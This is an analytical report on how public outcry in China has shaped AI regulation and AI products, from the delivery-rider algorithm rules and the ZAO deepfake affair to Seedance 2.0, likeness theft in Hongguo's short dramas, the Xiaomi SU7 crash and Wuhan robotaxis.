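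Officials probably tolerate a narrower range of moods now than in 2011. Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025) covers a two-month campaign that began in September 2025. A list that circulated online as a guide to what counted as negative included even mockery of "bizarre bosses". *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (Jiang, 2026) describes a February 2026 holiday campaign that targeted both AI misuse and the "malicious" stirring up of negative feelings. The same campaign could therefore remove both a deepfake and some of the angry posts about it.

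### Anger at a company

The censorship research suggests that much criticism of AI companies should stay online. But the state also has an economic reason to protect companies, and the CAC has repeatedly told platforms to remove posts that harm businesses. Global Times reported that platforms including WeChat, Weibo and Douyin had removed more than 86,000 items of false or misleading information about businesses by August 2023.

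A campaign in May 2025 targeted accounts that extorted companies by inventing damaging stories and charging a fee to delete them, according to Xinhua's *China launches crackdown on online defamation, extortion targeting businesses* (2025). China Daily reported that the campaign also covered "malicious complaints" against companies. Platforms may struggle to tell a malicious complaint from an angry one.

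The 2026 campaign is closer to the concerns of AI developers. MLex's *China targets AI-generated false business content in new campaign* (2026) reports that the campaign's targets include AI-generated falsehoods about businesses. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright" Special Campaign* (2026) begins its list of problems with people who hype negative information about a company around a stock listing, financial report or product launch. Many users first discover an AI product's faults at launch, when the company can still change course fairly easily. If platforms apply the notice broadly, they will remove criticism when it could be most useful.

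In June, during the campaign, major platforms drafted a pact under the CAC's guidance to police content that infringes companies' rights, according to Caixin's *China Targets Online Extortion in Defense of Private Enterprise* (2026). In August, after the campaign ended, the CAC announced penalties for accounts on Weibo, Douyin, RedNote and WeChat. Some had posted false information about the car industry, according to MLex's *China cracks down on online accounts undermining business, entrepreneurs* (2026).

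These announcements describe the targeted posts as false, malicious or unlawful, but do not show how often platforms also remove accurate criticism. *Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China* (2020) uses the term "economic censorship" for cases in which state-owned enterprises or large private companies press the state to suppress negative reports. Some AI developers may not need the state's help because they run their own platforms. ByteDance, for example, runs both the chatbot Doubao and the video platform Douyin, so its moderators may have to judge complaints about their own employer's product. There is no public evidence that they treat such complaints differently, but outsiders would find this hard to check.

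A lack of online criticism of an AI product is difficult to interpret, because people may be happy with the product or platforms may have removed the criticism. A large outcry that stays visible for days is stronger evidence, because it means many people were angry and the authorities either did not mind the posts or could not get them removed fast enough.

### What people object to

In *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, Bei Zhang (2025) used software to identify the topics and emotions in 20,037 Weibo posts on AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025. Government bodies, companies and other institutions mostly wrote about complying with the rules. Ordinary users wrote with satire, outrage and anxiety about misinformation, plagiarism and who deserves credit for creative work. These everyday harms have recognisable victims, such as artists whose work is copied.

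Posts about justice or existential worries drew up to 7.3 times as much engagement as posts that echoed official policy. Part of that gap may come from who was writing. Accounts with a gold badge, which Weibo gives to individuals with a large readership, averaged about 118 likes a post, compared with about 16 for the blue-badge accounts of organisations. That ratio is also 7.3, and popular writers would probably get more likes than a government office on almost any subject.

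The biggest outcry in the study was about cheating with AI. Posts under the hashtag #AICheating drew 2.3 billion views, and Zhang argues that the campaign contributed to national reforms on academic integrity in 2024. It may have, but the view count doesn't show how many people saw the posts, since one user can account for many views. The order of events is also weak evidence of influence, because education officials had their own reasons to worry about students handing in machine-written essays. To show that the hashtag mattered, a researcher would need drafts of the reforms from before and after it spread, or officials willing to explain what changed their minds.

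Weibo posts also come from people who care enough to write, so they are a poor guide to what most people think. Surveys can correct for that by asking a representative sample, but King and colleagues warn that people in China may not feel free to tell a researcher what they believe. Part of the reason for caution is that fellow citizens may report what they say. Yang found in *Participatory Censorship in Authoritarian Regimes* that more than half of the people he surveyed had reported online content at some point.

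Mild answers don't always come from fear, though. Yang argues in *Censoring the Small Stuff* that when censors remove much more than political threats, censorship comes to seem normal, so people stop objecting to it. A respondent who says the government handles the internet well may believe it or may be hiding a different opinion, and researchers can't tell which from a standard questionnaire.

This uncertainty affects comparisons between Chinese and American attitudes to AI, where the wording of a question can matter as much as the country. People in both countries can safely give an honest answer to "Do AI products make your life easier?", but a Chinese respondent has more reason than an American to answer favourably when asked "Does your government regulate AI well?" A gap between the countries on the first question would therefore be more believable than an equal gap on the second. The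 sample also matters, because an online panel of mostly young city dwellers will probably include more people who already use AI and like it.

Researchers can reduce the problem with a list experiment. They show half the respondents several harmless statements and the other half the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as "The government is too slow to punish AI companies". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, and usually nobody has to reveal their own opinion of it. The method needs a large sample for a precise estimate, but it would be a better test of whether Chinese users want tougher AI rules than asking them directly.

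## How public controversies entered China's algorithm and deepfake rules

The field experiments tested whether complaints make officials enforce existing rules. The histories of two early AI rules, one on recommendation algorithms and one on deepfakes, offer some evidence on whether public anger can also lead to new rules.

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) traced the requirements in the finished rules back through state media, official documents and conversations with people who had advised the drafters. He describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. A new product or event creates a problem, and Party ideology and Xi Jinping's priorities affect how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists and companies argue over what to do, and then ministries and Party bodies write the text. Ideas often move through the funnel in both directions. In Sheehan's account,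 the Party's worry about online content led to both the algorithm and deepfake rules, and outsiders changed what went into them.

### The Party's quarrel with a news app

Official interest in recommendation algorithms began with Toutiao, a ByteDance app that used an algorithm to choose news for each reader. By 2016 it was China's most popular news app. That December, ByteDance's founder told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not teach its users values. The People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, soon ran an editorial arguing that editors-in-chief were even more necessary in an age of algorithms. In September 2017 its website published attacks on recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

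Some of the criticism was about ordinary harms, such as misleading medical advertisements. Sheehan thinks control mattered more. The Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for promoting a story, but Toutiao let software choose which stories to promote. In December 2019 the CAC issued rules that required platforms to steer their recommendations and trending lists towards approved content, so it was regulating recommendation algorithms well before delivery riders became a national issue.

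### The riders' deadlines

In 2020, Meituan and Ele.me together controlled about 98% of China's food-delivery market. Their algorithms assigned each order to a rider and set his route, deadline and pay. On 8 September, the magazine Renwu published a long investigation of the algorithms' effects, which Chuang (2020), a left-wing collective, translated into English. A Meituan station manager told the magazine that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018.

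Riders who arrived late lost pay and got bad reviews, so many ran red lights or rode against the traffic. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had studied riders since 2017, called this an "inverse algorithm", the riders' only way of coping with a system they could not challenge. She thought the shrinking deadlines were the main reason for the growing number of accidents. Renwu drew heavily on her work and that of other labour sociologists, who had been describing the problem for some time before the magazine's article made it a scandal.

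The article's original link on Weibo drew 3.16 million views. The day after publication, Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility and more time in bad weather. Ele.me announced a button that let customers offer to wait a little longer, which critics said only shifted responsibility to the customer. Caixin Global's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) credited media exposure with forcing the companies to ease deadlines. Since they responded within a day, it is hard to think of another explanation. But the concessions required little of the companies, and riders pointed out that the app still gave them impossible directions.

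State media joined in the criticism, and a well-known television anchor urged the companies to treat riders as people, not machines. Sheehan and Du (2022) argue in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* that Renwu was lucky with its timing. The government was turning against large technology companies, and over the following year it cancelled the stock-market listing of Alibaba's financial affiliate and fined Meituan about $530 million. Renwu belongs to a state-owned publishing house, but in March 2020 censors had still removed its interview with a doctor who had shared early warnings about the coronavirus.

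### How the worker clause was written

In July 2021 seven agencies told delivery platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to judge riders, adopt a "moderate" one with looser deadlines, and keep riders' incomes above the minimum wage. On 27 August the CAC published its draft rule on recommendation algorithms, which Toner, Creemers and Webster (2021) translated as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*. Article 17 required companies that dispatch workers to protect workers' rights and improve the algorithms that allocate orders and set pay, hours, rewards and penalties.

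The final *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) took effect on 1 March 2022. They moved the clause to Article 20 and specifically mentioned workers' rights to pay, rest and holidays.

The clause was already in the August draft put out for public comment, so the consultation cannot have produced it. Advisers who worked on the rule told Sheehan that it was added because of the Renwu article and the outcry. Their account is believable partly because the clause is so out of place. The rest of the rule is mostly about what people see and buy online, and the CAC has no particular responsibility for labour.

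The clause is also vague. It sets no minimum delivery time or maximum working day, so inspectors have no numerical limits to check a company against, unlike in the pollution experiment. The rule sets fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for breaking many of its articles, but for Article 20 it only refers agencies to other laws. Several duties about political content also have no fine of their own, so the lack of one for Article 20 doesn't show that regulators cared less about workers.

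### Whether riders' conditions improved

The companies responded to the rules. Meituan wrote in the public version of its filing that its algorithm calculates four delivery times and gives the rider the longest. In July 2022, an engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority.

Riders noticed less of a difference. A few months after the July guidance, Seow and Zhang (2021) of the news agency AFP spoke to a rider whose deadline still included the restaurant's cooking time and who took the blame if the food was late.

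The available accident figures are too limited to show whether delivery work has become safer since 2020. Hong Kong Labour Rights Monitor's *£4,000 for a Life?* reports more than 12,000 traffic accidents involving delivery workers in 2023 but gives no comparable number for 2020. The workforce has also grown, from about 6 million riders in 2020 to more than 10 million, so accidents could rise even if each delivery became safer. *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China* (Xu, Ru and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on riders' injuries, still lists strict deadlines and algorithmic management among the conditions that may put riders at risk.

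More concrete changes came in 2026. One rider told China Daily that he now gets six or seven orders at a time, down from as many as 12, and that penalties for late deliveries ended early in the year. Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) reports that in late July, delivery apps in parts of Suzhou began extending riders' deadlines by the time they spent at red lights. Xinhua's *超2500万人受益！平台劳动规则变了* (2026) reports that 18 delivery, ride-hailing and freight platforms had signed agreements on labour rules and algorithms by 10 November, covering more than 25 million workers.

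State media have reason to report progress, so their admissions are more informative than their success stories. Xinhua concedes in *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026) that the delivery countdown may still push some riders to speed or run red lights, behaviour Renwu had described six years earlier.

The changes of 2026 also owe more to labour policy than to Article 20. In April the central Party and government leadership issued guidelines for platforms to consult unions and workers' representatives on pay and delivery times (Caixin Global, *Tech Brief (April 27)*, 2026). In October the labour ministry proposed a more detailed rule that would require human review of any decision to ban a worker's account and give companies 48 hours to answer complaints about pay or hours (Sixth Tone, *China Drafts Landmark Gig Worker Labor Rights Rules*, 2026).

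The Next Web's *China orders its apps to stop sending orders to exhausted drivers* links the April guidelines to the government's wish for workers to earn and spend more, and describes the earlier 2021 guidance as "narrowly implemented". The 2020 outcry produced a legal clause within 16 months, but it probably doesn't explain everything riders gained by 2026.

### Face-swapping and ZAO

Face-swapping became a public issue in China in February 2019, when an internet user put the actress Yang Mi's face on another actress in a clip from a 1994 television series. The video went viral, and he took it down and apologised within two days. In April, after some ministries had raised the problem, a legislative committee added a ban on falsified likenesses to the draft Civil Code, and the ban is now in Article 1019.

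In August 2019 the social media company Momo released ZAO, an app that used a single photograph to put the user's face on an actor in a short film clip. Within days it was the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store.

Users then read the terms, which gave the company a free, permanent and irrevocable right to use whatever they uploaded and to pass that right on to others. They posted many bad reviews, and WeChat blocked links to the app, citing security risks. Momo quickly revised the terms. It promised to use uploads only to improve the app unless users agreed to more, and to erase from its servers whatever users deleted. In early September the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology summoned the company and told it to correct its handling of personal data. Momo had revised the terms before the ministry announced the meeting, which suggests that pressure from users had some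 effect on its own, although the company may have expected the summons.

Journalists also asked the CAC's deputy director about ZAO. In November 2019 the agency and two other government bodies issued rules on online audio and video that banned using deep learning to make fake news and required conspicuous labels on "false audiovisual information". Sheehan thinks the rules were probably a hurried response to the outcry, which would explain their vagueness. The CAC reposted on its website an analysis praising the agency for meeting the public's urgent demands.

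ZAO's users had objected most to what a company could do with their faces, but the new rules did not address this. The CAC wrote mainly about fakes that might mislead other people, a danger that news coverage of ZAO had also raised. The agency seems to have picked the part of the controversy closest to its own job of policing content.

### From "deepfakes" to labels

Companies influenced the next version. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, which owns WeChat, argued in a report that "deepfake" was an unscientific word that gave a useful technology a bad reputation. The institute proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term that had never appeared in state media. In January 2022 the CAC used that term in the title of a draft rule.

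The rule may have been broader than Tencent wanted. Tencent's report described many uses of AI besides face-swapping, and the rule covered them too, including AI-written text. Sheehan can't tell whether regulators took the broad definition from Tencent or had already planned it.

The final deep synthesis rule took effect on 10 January 2023. If an app edits people's faces, voices or other biometric features, its provider must remind users to get those people's consent. All generated or edited content must carry a digital watermark, and content that might mislead the public also needs a visible label.

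Article 9 of the rule on recommendation algorithms had already required platforms that find unlabelled AI-made content to label it before letting it spread further. Unlike the worker clause, this duty carries a fine. The labelling measures in force since 1 September 2025 also require AI services to put visible or audible labels on many kinds of content and to record its origin in the file's metadata. Platforms must check that metadata.

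Chinese regulators have required some form of labeling since soon after the ZAO affair. But by 2025 generative AI was in everyday use and regulators had many newer reasons to want labels, so ZAO is at best a distant cause of the current labeling requirement.

### Would the rules have come anyway?

Nobody can rerun Chinese politics without the Renwu article or ZAO. But the record of what officials were doing beforehand allows a reasonable guess about each requirement:

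| Requirement | Public controversy | Earlier official interest | Likely without the controversy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer recommendations towards approved content | Little needed, as state media led the criticism | Strong since 2017 | Yes |
| Protect workers whom algorithms dispatch | Delivery riders, 2020 | Little sign of it at the CAC | Probably not in this rule |
| Label fake audio and video (2019 rules) | ZAO, 2019 | A CAC-backed committee was studying deepfakes | Probably, but later |
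| The broader deep synthesis rule | Face-swapping videos and ZAO | On the Party's list by 2020 | Yes, perhaps in a different form |

The committee is the best evidence that a deepfake rule was coming anyway. In early 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up the committee to study AI's effects on online content, and the committee chose recommendation algorithms and deepfakes as two of its first subjects. That was months before ZAO appeared. Chinese newspapers had also been reporting American research on deepfakes since 2018, so officials would have learned of the danger without a Chinese scandal. The February video may still have helped put deepfakes on the committee's list, because the record does not show whether the video or the list came first.

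In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee included algorithms and deepfakes in a five-year plan for new laws. The plan came three months after the Renwu article, so anger over the treatment of delivery riders might have helped get algorithms into it. The CAC's earlier work is a simpler explanation, and it also accounts for the plan's inclusion of deepfakes.

It is harder to say what would have happened to food-delivery riders without Renwu's article. Reported strikes by these workers rose from 10 in 2017 to at least 45 in 2019, which gave officials a separate reason to act, and the labour ministry might have issued guidance on its own. But it seems unlikely that an internet regulator would have included provisions on delivery riders' holidays in a rule about news feeds.

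### State, society and market

These histories bear on a dispute over how China's AI norms are made. Chen and Xu see the norms as a joint product of state, society and companies, while researchers who write about "digital authoritarianism" stress the Party's wish to strengthen its control. Some researchers fall in between and describe a central government that has to balance the interests of its own agencies and local officials.

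Chen and Xu support their case with rules that have little to do with political control. The rule on recommendation algorithms bans unfair price differences based on customers' habits, after widespread anger at apps that charged loyal customers more. They also argue that China built its elaborate system for limiting children's time on games and videos because many parents wanted it. In their view, a government worried only about its survival would have no reason to care how long children talk to chatbots.

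But such a government would still have good reason to please parents. Chen and Xu's main evidence, a large collection of laws, standards and company policies, shows that many groups helped make the rules, but not who wins when the state and the public disagree. The state and much of the public also often agree on their two cases, protecting minors and regulating content. Chen and Xu chose these cases partly because the tools first developed in less sensitive areas, and they accept that politically sensitive subjects need separate study.

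The riders offer a better test because some of them wanted to bargain for themselves, which the Party would not accept. The state told platforms to provide the gentler algorithms the public wanted, but police detained the leaders of riders who organised strikes.

Society and companies can therefore influence a rule, but the Party decides which demands are allowed to compete. The worker clause and the term "deep synthesis" do not seem to have come from the leadership, which fits Chen and Xu's general argument. The top-down view better explains why the rules appeared and why some of the people most affected had no independent say in them. The outcry also depended partly on the state, since censors could have deleted the Renwu article and state television chose to amplify it.

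### What a history like this can prove

Dates can rule out some explanations. ZAO cannot have caused the Civil Code's ban on falsified likenesses, because legislators had drafted it months earlier. The consultation cannot have produced the worker clause, because the clause was already in the August draft. The advisers' testimony supports a link between the controversy over riders and the rules, but advisers may prefer to remember a government that listened to the public, and they may not know what senior officials discussed without them.

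Official explanations are even less useful for identifying motives. The CAC justified the rule on recommendation algorithms by citing risks to ideological security, social fairness and users' rights, according to a text published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The list does not rank these reasons, so it is consistent with both Sheehan's view and Chen and Xu's.

Another limit of Sheehan's method is that he worked backwards from finished rules, so he could find only controversies that had influenced them. He would have missed any outcry that officials ignored, which makes the two successes he found weak evidence of how often public anger changes a rule. To estimate that, a researcher would have to list all the large controversies over algorithms in those years and check how many led to a new requirement. Deleted posts would make the list incomplete, and the missing controversies would probably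 include many of those that officials least wanted to act on.

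## AI products changed, or left unchanged, after a public outcry

Regulators issued rules about three months after the outcry over ZAO and 16 months after the outcry over delivery riders. A company can change its own product much faster. In February 2026, ByteDance restricted its new video generator the same day a popular reviewer showed what it could do with his photograph.

### Seedance 2.0, day by day

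Seedance 2.0 generates video and sound together. Users describe a scene in words or supply pictures, clips and recordings for it to imitate, and get several connected shots in about a minute. ByteDance opened a test version to users of its app Jimeng on Saturday 7 February, according to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*.

On 9 February Pan Tianhong, the founder of the technology video outlet MediaStorm, posted a test of the model on the video site Bilibili. He had uploaded a photograph of his face but no recording of his voice, and the model produced a voice almost identical to his own. It also recreated his office and showed him from behind. Pan called the results "terrifying", and his post drew millions of views. A photograph reveals very little about how someone speaks, so the model had probably learned to link Pan's face with his voice from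 videos he had published.

That same Monday, Jimeng's operators said they were making urgent changes "based on user feedback" and would stop accepting realistic photos or videos of people as references, TechNode reports. The model stayed online, and users could still work from text or from pictures without real people. Accounts differ slightly on how quickly ByteDance acted because CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster, gives Monday as the release date, while Sixth Tone counts from Saturday.

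ByteDance soon allowed real people in AI videos again, with restrictions. The Jimeng and Doubao apps added a live check in which users record their own face and voice before the app makes a digital double of them. Xinyue (2026) reported in *字节发布Seedance 2.0,豆包、即梦官宣接入* that verified users of the two phone apps could put their doubles into videos when ByteDance officially launched Seedance 2.0 on Thursday 12 February. The web versions of both products and Doubao's desktop program still refused real faces. According to Sixth Tone, the system also blocked direct uploads of celebrities' faces.

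No regulator is known to have acted before the restriction on Jimeng. The CAC announced the results of investigations into several platforms on the day of the launch, but these concerned missing AI labels, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*. The CAC's first known action against Jimeng was a warning over labels on 28 April, 78 days after the restriction. The authorities also penalised the staff responsible, according to Jiang's *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (2026). Hollywood studios also sent ByteDance legal letters, but Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026) reported the company's promises to them a week after Jimeng's change.

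Of all the Chinese cases here, this one looks most like a response to users. The change came within hours, addressed exactly what Pan had demonstrated, and did not coincide with any new rule. An official may still have called ByteDance privately. The company also had a legal reason to hurry, because the deep synthesis rule already required providers to remind users to get consent before editing someone's face or voice. Pan had shown millions of people, presumably including some at the CAC, how easily a user could skip getting consent.

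The outcry may have changed less than it seems. ByteDance had probably prepared the live identity check for the launch, since it is unlikely to have designed, built and tested one in a few hours. If so, Pan's video led the company to introduce a planned safeguard earlier or to apply it more widely.

The check makes it harder for a stranger to upload Pan's photograph, but it does not remove whatever the model learned about his voice. Some indirect evidence suggests that the limits on famous people lasted. Reallusion's *Seedance 2.0 Policy & Guidelines for Wan 2.2 Animate and Seedance 2.0*, a notice from a software vendor that offers the model to its customers, says that ByteDance's filter for sexual and other adult content has become less strict but that celebrities and public figures are still blocked. The notice does not cover the Chinese apps.

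### Actors and the short dramas

A slower dispute involves another ByteDance product, the short-drama app Hongguo. Short dramas are series made for phones, with episodes that often last only a minute or two. Hongguo dominates the market and had 168 million daily users in July 2026, according to DoNews' *85花顶流硬刚“短剧一哥”，红果遭遇肖像权大考*. Many producers now generate their casts with AI. The research firm DataEye counted about 222,000 new AI and animated dramas on Douyin in the first half of the year, and by June roughly 70% of the new ones had realistic human characters.

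In March a group of voice actors, including some from the animated film *Nezha*, publicly condemned unauthorised clones of their voices. Many video makers then deleted their clips, according to OECD's *Chinese Voice Actors Protest AI Voice Cloning, Content Creators Remove Infringing Videos* (2026). Less than a month later, though, OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Causes Economic Harm to Chinese Voice Actors* (2026) described actors who were still losing contracts and struggling to collect the evidence to sue. Both pages are machine-written summaries of news reports, so they are weak evidence of how many clips were deleted. Li's *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse* (2026) reports that in November the voice actor Ji Guanlin said people had used her voice and those of many colleagues without permission.

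Screen actors began complaining at about the same time. *赵丽颖起诉红果短剧！* (Red Star News, 2026) lists several of their statements. Yang Zi's studio said on 20 March that an AI drama had used her image and that it had hired lawyers. Jackson Yee's studio followed on 5 April, and the studios of Deng Wei and Zhang Jingyi on 6 April. Deng's face had apparently been used for a character in scenes that some viewers found too explicit. A Hongguo customer-service worker said that AI dramas were a new genre and that Hongguo's review of them might be imperfect.

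On 2 April the actors' committee of the national federation of radio and television associations issued its own statement, covered in MLex's *Chinese actors' body pushes against unauthorized AI use of likeness, voice* (2026). The committee objected both to AI fakes of actors and to developers training models on actors' faces and voices. It told platforms to check that producers had permission, remove existing copies at once and keep records that could help actors sue, according to China Youth Daily's *“赵丽颖起诉红果短剧”，引关注* (2026). The committee cannot enforce these demands, but its statement made a few stars' separate complaints look like a problem for the whole profession.

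Hongguo started removing dramas within days. By 6 April it had checked 15,000 works and acted against 670, and it took down 3,522 more within a week. IT Times (2026) reported in *赵丽颖起诉红果短剧 AI“盗脸”风波何时止？* that the total passed 10,000 by the end of the month. That last figure is for "low-quality" AI dramas, so it may include some that didn't copy anyone's face.

In July Hongguo told producers to stop reusing the same AI faces and to get permission for copyrighted characters, costumes and portraits, according to *红果短剧将整治“高频AI脸”* (Beijing News, 2026). This was partly to spare viewers from seeing near-identical characters in one series after another, which has little to do with actors' rights. In August Hongguo addressed those rights more directly by giving producers a free tool that checks their material for copied faces before they upload it.

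People without fans or lawyers had a harder time. The drama *Taohuazan* (Peach Blossom Hairpin) gave a greedy and lecherous villain the face of a make-up artist known as Baicai. IT Times reports that the platform Hongguo removed the drama after its producer failed to show within 72 hours that it had the right to use the material, and barred the producer from uploading for 15 days. Baicai sought redress from the producer for months without getting a proper answer. The 72-hour rule still helped her because it required the producer to prove it had permission, so the platform did not have to recognise her face.

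### Zhao Liying goes to court

Zhao Liying, one of China's best-known actresses, sued the company that runs the Hongguo platform, the Douyin company that wholly owns it, and a private individual surnamed Shi. The Mentougou District People's Court in Beijing held the hearing online on 10 November 2026. Zhao's side alleges that dramas on Hongguo blended her features into their characters and that some used her picture on their covers to attract viewers. She wants the defendants to stop, apologise publicly and pay compensation.

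No public court document confirms the alleged face-swapping, according to 凤凰网's *赵丽颖把红果短剧告了，抖音关联公司也成被告* (2026). The court had published no judgment by 19 November, according to 三立新聞網's *有夠狂！趙麗穎連抖音母公司也一起告* (2026), a report from Taiwan. The same report says that Zhao is claiming 810,000 yuan, but that figure is doubtful because 第一现场's *赵丽颖因肖像权纠纷起诉* (2026) attributes the same sum to her separate case against a company in Henan province. In July Zhao won 30,000 yuan from a maker of household chemicals in another dispute over her name and likeness, according to 第一现场's *赵丽颖维权胜诉获赔3万* (2026). Neither amount would matter much to ByteDance, which is probably more concerned about the publicity and the risk of similar claims from other actors.

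By the time of the hearing, Hongguo also faced pressure from the National Radio and Television Administration, which oversees broadcasting and online drama. On 1 November, the regulator had begun a two-month campaign against vulgar and repetitive short dramas. Li reports that "face theft" and "voice theft" are among the campaign's main targets. News of Zhao's suit did not spread widely until 12 November, so it cannot have prompted the campaign. The actors' protests in the spring may have prompted it, though the regulator also had older complaints about the genre.

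On 9 November, the day before the hearing, Hongguo began letting producers register proof that they had permission to use a face. On 17 November, five days after the suit became a leading topic on Weibo, it published figures on its efforts against copied likenesses. The lawsuit, the campaign and the online attention came so close together that it is unclear from the dates which of them prompted the company to act. The registration system must have taken time to build, and Hongguo may have planned it well before any of the three.

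The figures of 17 November, reported in 央视财经's *红果短剧，最新公告！* (2026), show that by October Hongguo had blocked, removed or repaired 43,992 works that it suspected of copying someone's likeness. The company says its own checks caught 99% of them in advance, which leaves about 440, although some headlines said 43,000 dramas had been taken offline. Since April the platform had also received more than 1,500 complaints and upheld about 60%, or roughly 900. That is more than the 440 works, possibly because several complaints can concern the same drama. Hongguo admitted that producers were getting past its filters by blending faces or altering the original pictures.

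Those figures come from a defendant in a pending lawsuit, and nobody outside the company has checked them. Still, they suggest that the actors' complaints led to lasting changes in how Hongguo reviews dramas. It is unclear whether viewers now see fewer stolen faces, because the number of AI dramas was growing quickly and Hongguo has not published the share that contain stolen faces.

### The Xiaomi crash

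The same pressures apply to AI products that can kill people. On the night of 29 March 2025, three university students died in a Xiaomi SU7 electric car on a motorway in Anhui province. The car's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed but needs a human to keep watching the road, was driving at 116 kilometres an hour towards a lane closed for roadworks. Data Xiaomi released three days later showed that the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car. The driver took over, but within seconds the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 kilometres an hour.

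Relatives of the dead and many other people online demanded an explanation. Some of the anger was at Chinese carmakers for marketing such systems as "smart driving", which could easily persuade drivers to relax. On 16 April, 18 days after the crash, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in representatives of nearly 60 companies and told them not to exaggerate what their systems could do and to test software thoroughly before sending it to customers' cars. According to widely circulated notes of the meeting, it also banned terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" from advertisements. At the Shanghai motor show a week later, many exhibitors talked about "assisted driving" and safety.

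The policy predated the crash. In February, a month earlier, the ministry and the market regulator had issued a notice that tightened control of software updates and warned carmakers against misleading publicity. The April meeting was officially about carrying out that notice. The crash probably made the ministry stricter and certainly made carmakers more willing to listen.

Three deaths and a national scandal led to new wording in advertisements in less than three weeks, but a recall of the car took nearly six months. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled about 117,000 SU7s to update their software, because the motorway assistance could fail to recognise or warn of some unusual hazards. The ministry published a draft mandatory safety standard for such systems the same month.

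### Complaints that changed little

Taxi drivers in Wuhan had much less success. By mid-2024 Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, was running more than 400 cars in the city, with discounted rides costing as little as 4 yuan. In June a local taxi company with 159 cars asked the transport authorities in a letter to limit the service because its drivers were losing income and some had given up. The letter spread online, and in July the future of drivers' jobs became a national topic.

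The drivers did not get what they had asked for, and neither the city nor Baidu announced any limit in response. Apollo Go provided about 1.1 million rides across all its cities in the last quarter of 2024, up from about 900,000 in the second quarter. Officials may have quietly held back some permits, which would not be visible in those totals. Wuhan's government, which had tried to attract the industry for years, later passed a local law to support driverless vehicles.

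This result fits poorly with the idea that officials give way to people who can cause unrest. Taxi drivers, unlike the scattered users of an app, can block a city's roads. But the robotaxis had permits, so officials could not satisfy the drivers by enforcing an existing rule. Limiting them would also have hurt an industry the city wanted to develop and annoyed passengers who liked the cheap rides. The drivers wanted officials to change a policy, whereas Pan had exposed a fault that ByteDance could fix without giving up its product.

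The video platform iQIYI also kept its plans after an outcry. On 20 April 2026 it unveiled Nadou Pro, a database of performers who might let AI productions use their digital doubles. Jiang (2026), in *AI database to create actors' digital doubles fuels online debate*, describes a wide argument over whether such doubles would replace actors. iQIYI said that 117 performers had joined, but representatives of several well-known actors denied that the actors had signed any AI licence. The company then said that joining showed only a willingness to discuss AI projects and that each role would need a separate agreement, DoNews reports.

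That answer dealt with consent but not the fear of losing work. Some performers do not share that fear. In August the actress Qi Wei launched an official digital double, which then played a character in an AI drama promoted by Hongguo. Supporting actors and voice actors may lose work long before stars do, so the people with the most reason to object to licensed doubles may also have the least influence over the platforms.

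### Comparing the cases

The table counts days from Pan's video for Seedance, from Yang Zi's statement for the short dramas, and from the crash for Xiaomi.

| Case | Who complained | Harm | Who acted first | Days to the first change | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | A popular reviewer, then other users | Voice and likeness copied from a photo | ByteDance | 0 | Partly: verified users could appear again after 3 days |
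| Cloned voices in online videos | Voice actors | Copied voices, lost work | Individual video makers | Unknown | No, copying continued |
| Short dramas | Screen actors and their industry body | Copied faces | Hongguo | 17, to the first reported mass removal | Yes, but some copies still get through |
| *Taohuazan* | A make-up artist | Her face given to a villain | Hongguo | Unknown | The platform removed the drama, but the producer never properly answered her |
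| Xiaomi SU7 | Bereaved relatives and the wider public | Three deaths | Industry ministry | 18 | Yes: a recall and a draft standard followed |
| iQIYI's performer database | Actors' representatives, fans and other users | Disputed consent, fear of replacement | iQIYI, with an explanation | No change to the plan | – |
| Wuhan robotaxis | Taxi drivers and a taxi company | Lost income | Nobody, publicly | No change | – |

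ByteDance owns both Jimeng and Hongguo, so a difference in corporate attitude is unlikely to explain why Jimeng changed in a day and Hongguo over several months. Jimeng's problem was easier to fix, because one team could block one kind of input. Hongguo has to judge a huge number of videos from outside producers, some of whom disguise what they have copied. Hongguo also had more to lose, because AI dramas were filling its catalogue, while Seedance had not officially launched.

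In the cases where complaints worked, the company could meet the demand and keep offering the product. ByteDance still offers digital doubles, Hongguo still shows AI dramas and Xiaomi still sells driver assistance. By contrast, Wuhan's taxi drivers wanted fewer robotaxis, which would have directly reduced Baidu's business. The pattern is based on very few cases, but it fits the field experiments, in which factories mostly complied by using equipment they already owned.

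### Why success looks more common than it is

Five of the seven outcries in the table led to some change, but the table over-represents successful ones, as Sheehan's histories did. Journalists report on companies that back down, but may never cover complaints that companies ignore.

Selective press coverage could make public outcry look far more effective than it is. In a hypothetical case, Chinese users start 1,000 campaigns against AI products in a year and companies give way to 50 of them, a success rate of 5%. If the press reports 40 of those successes but only 20 of the 950 failures, a reader who finds all 60 reported cases will see that two thirds of them worked.

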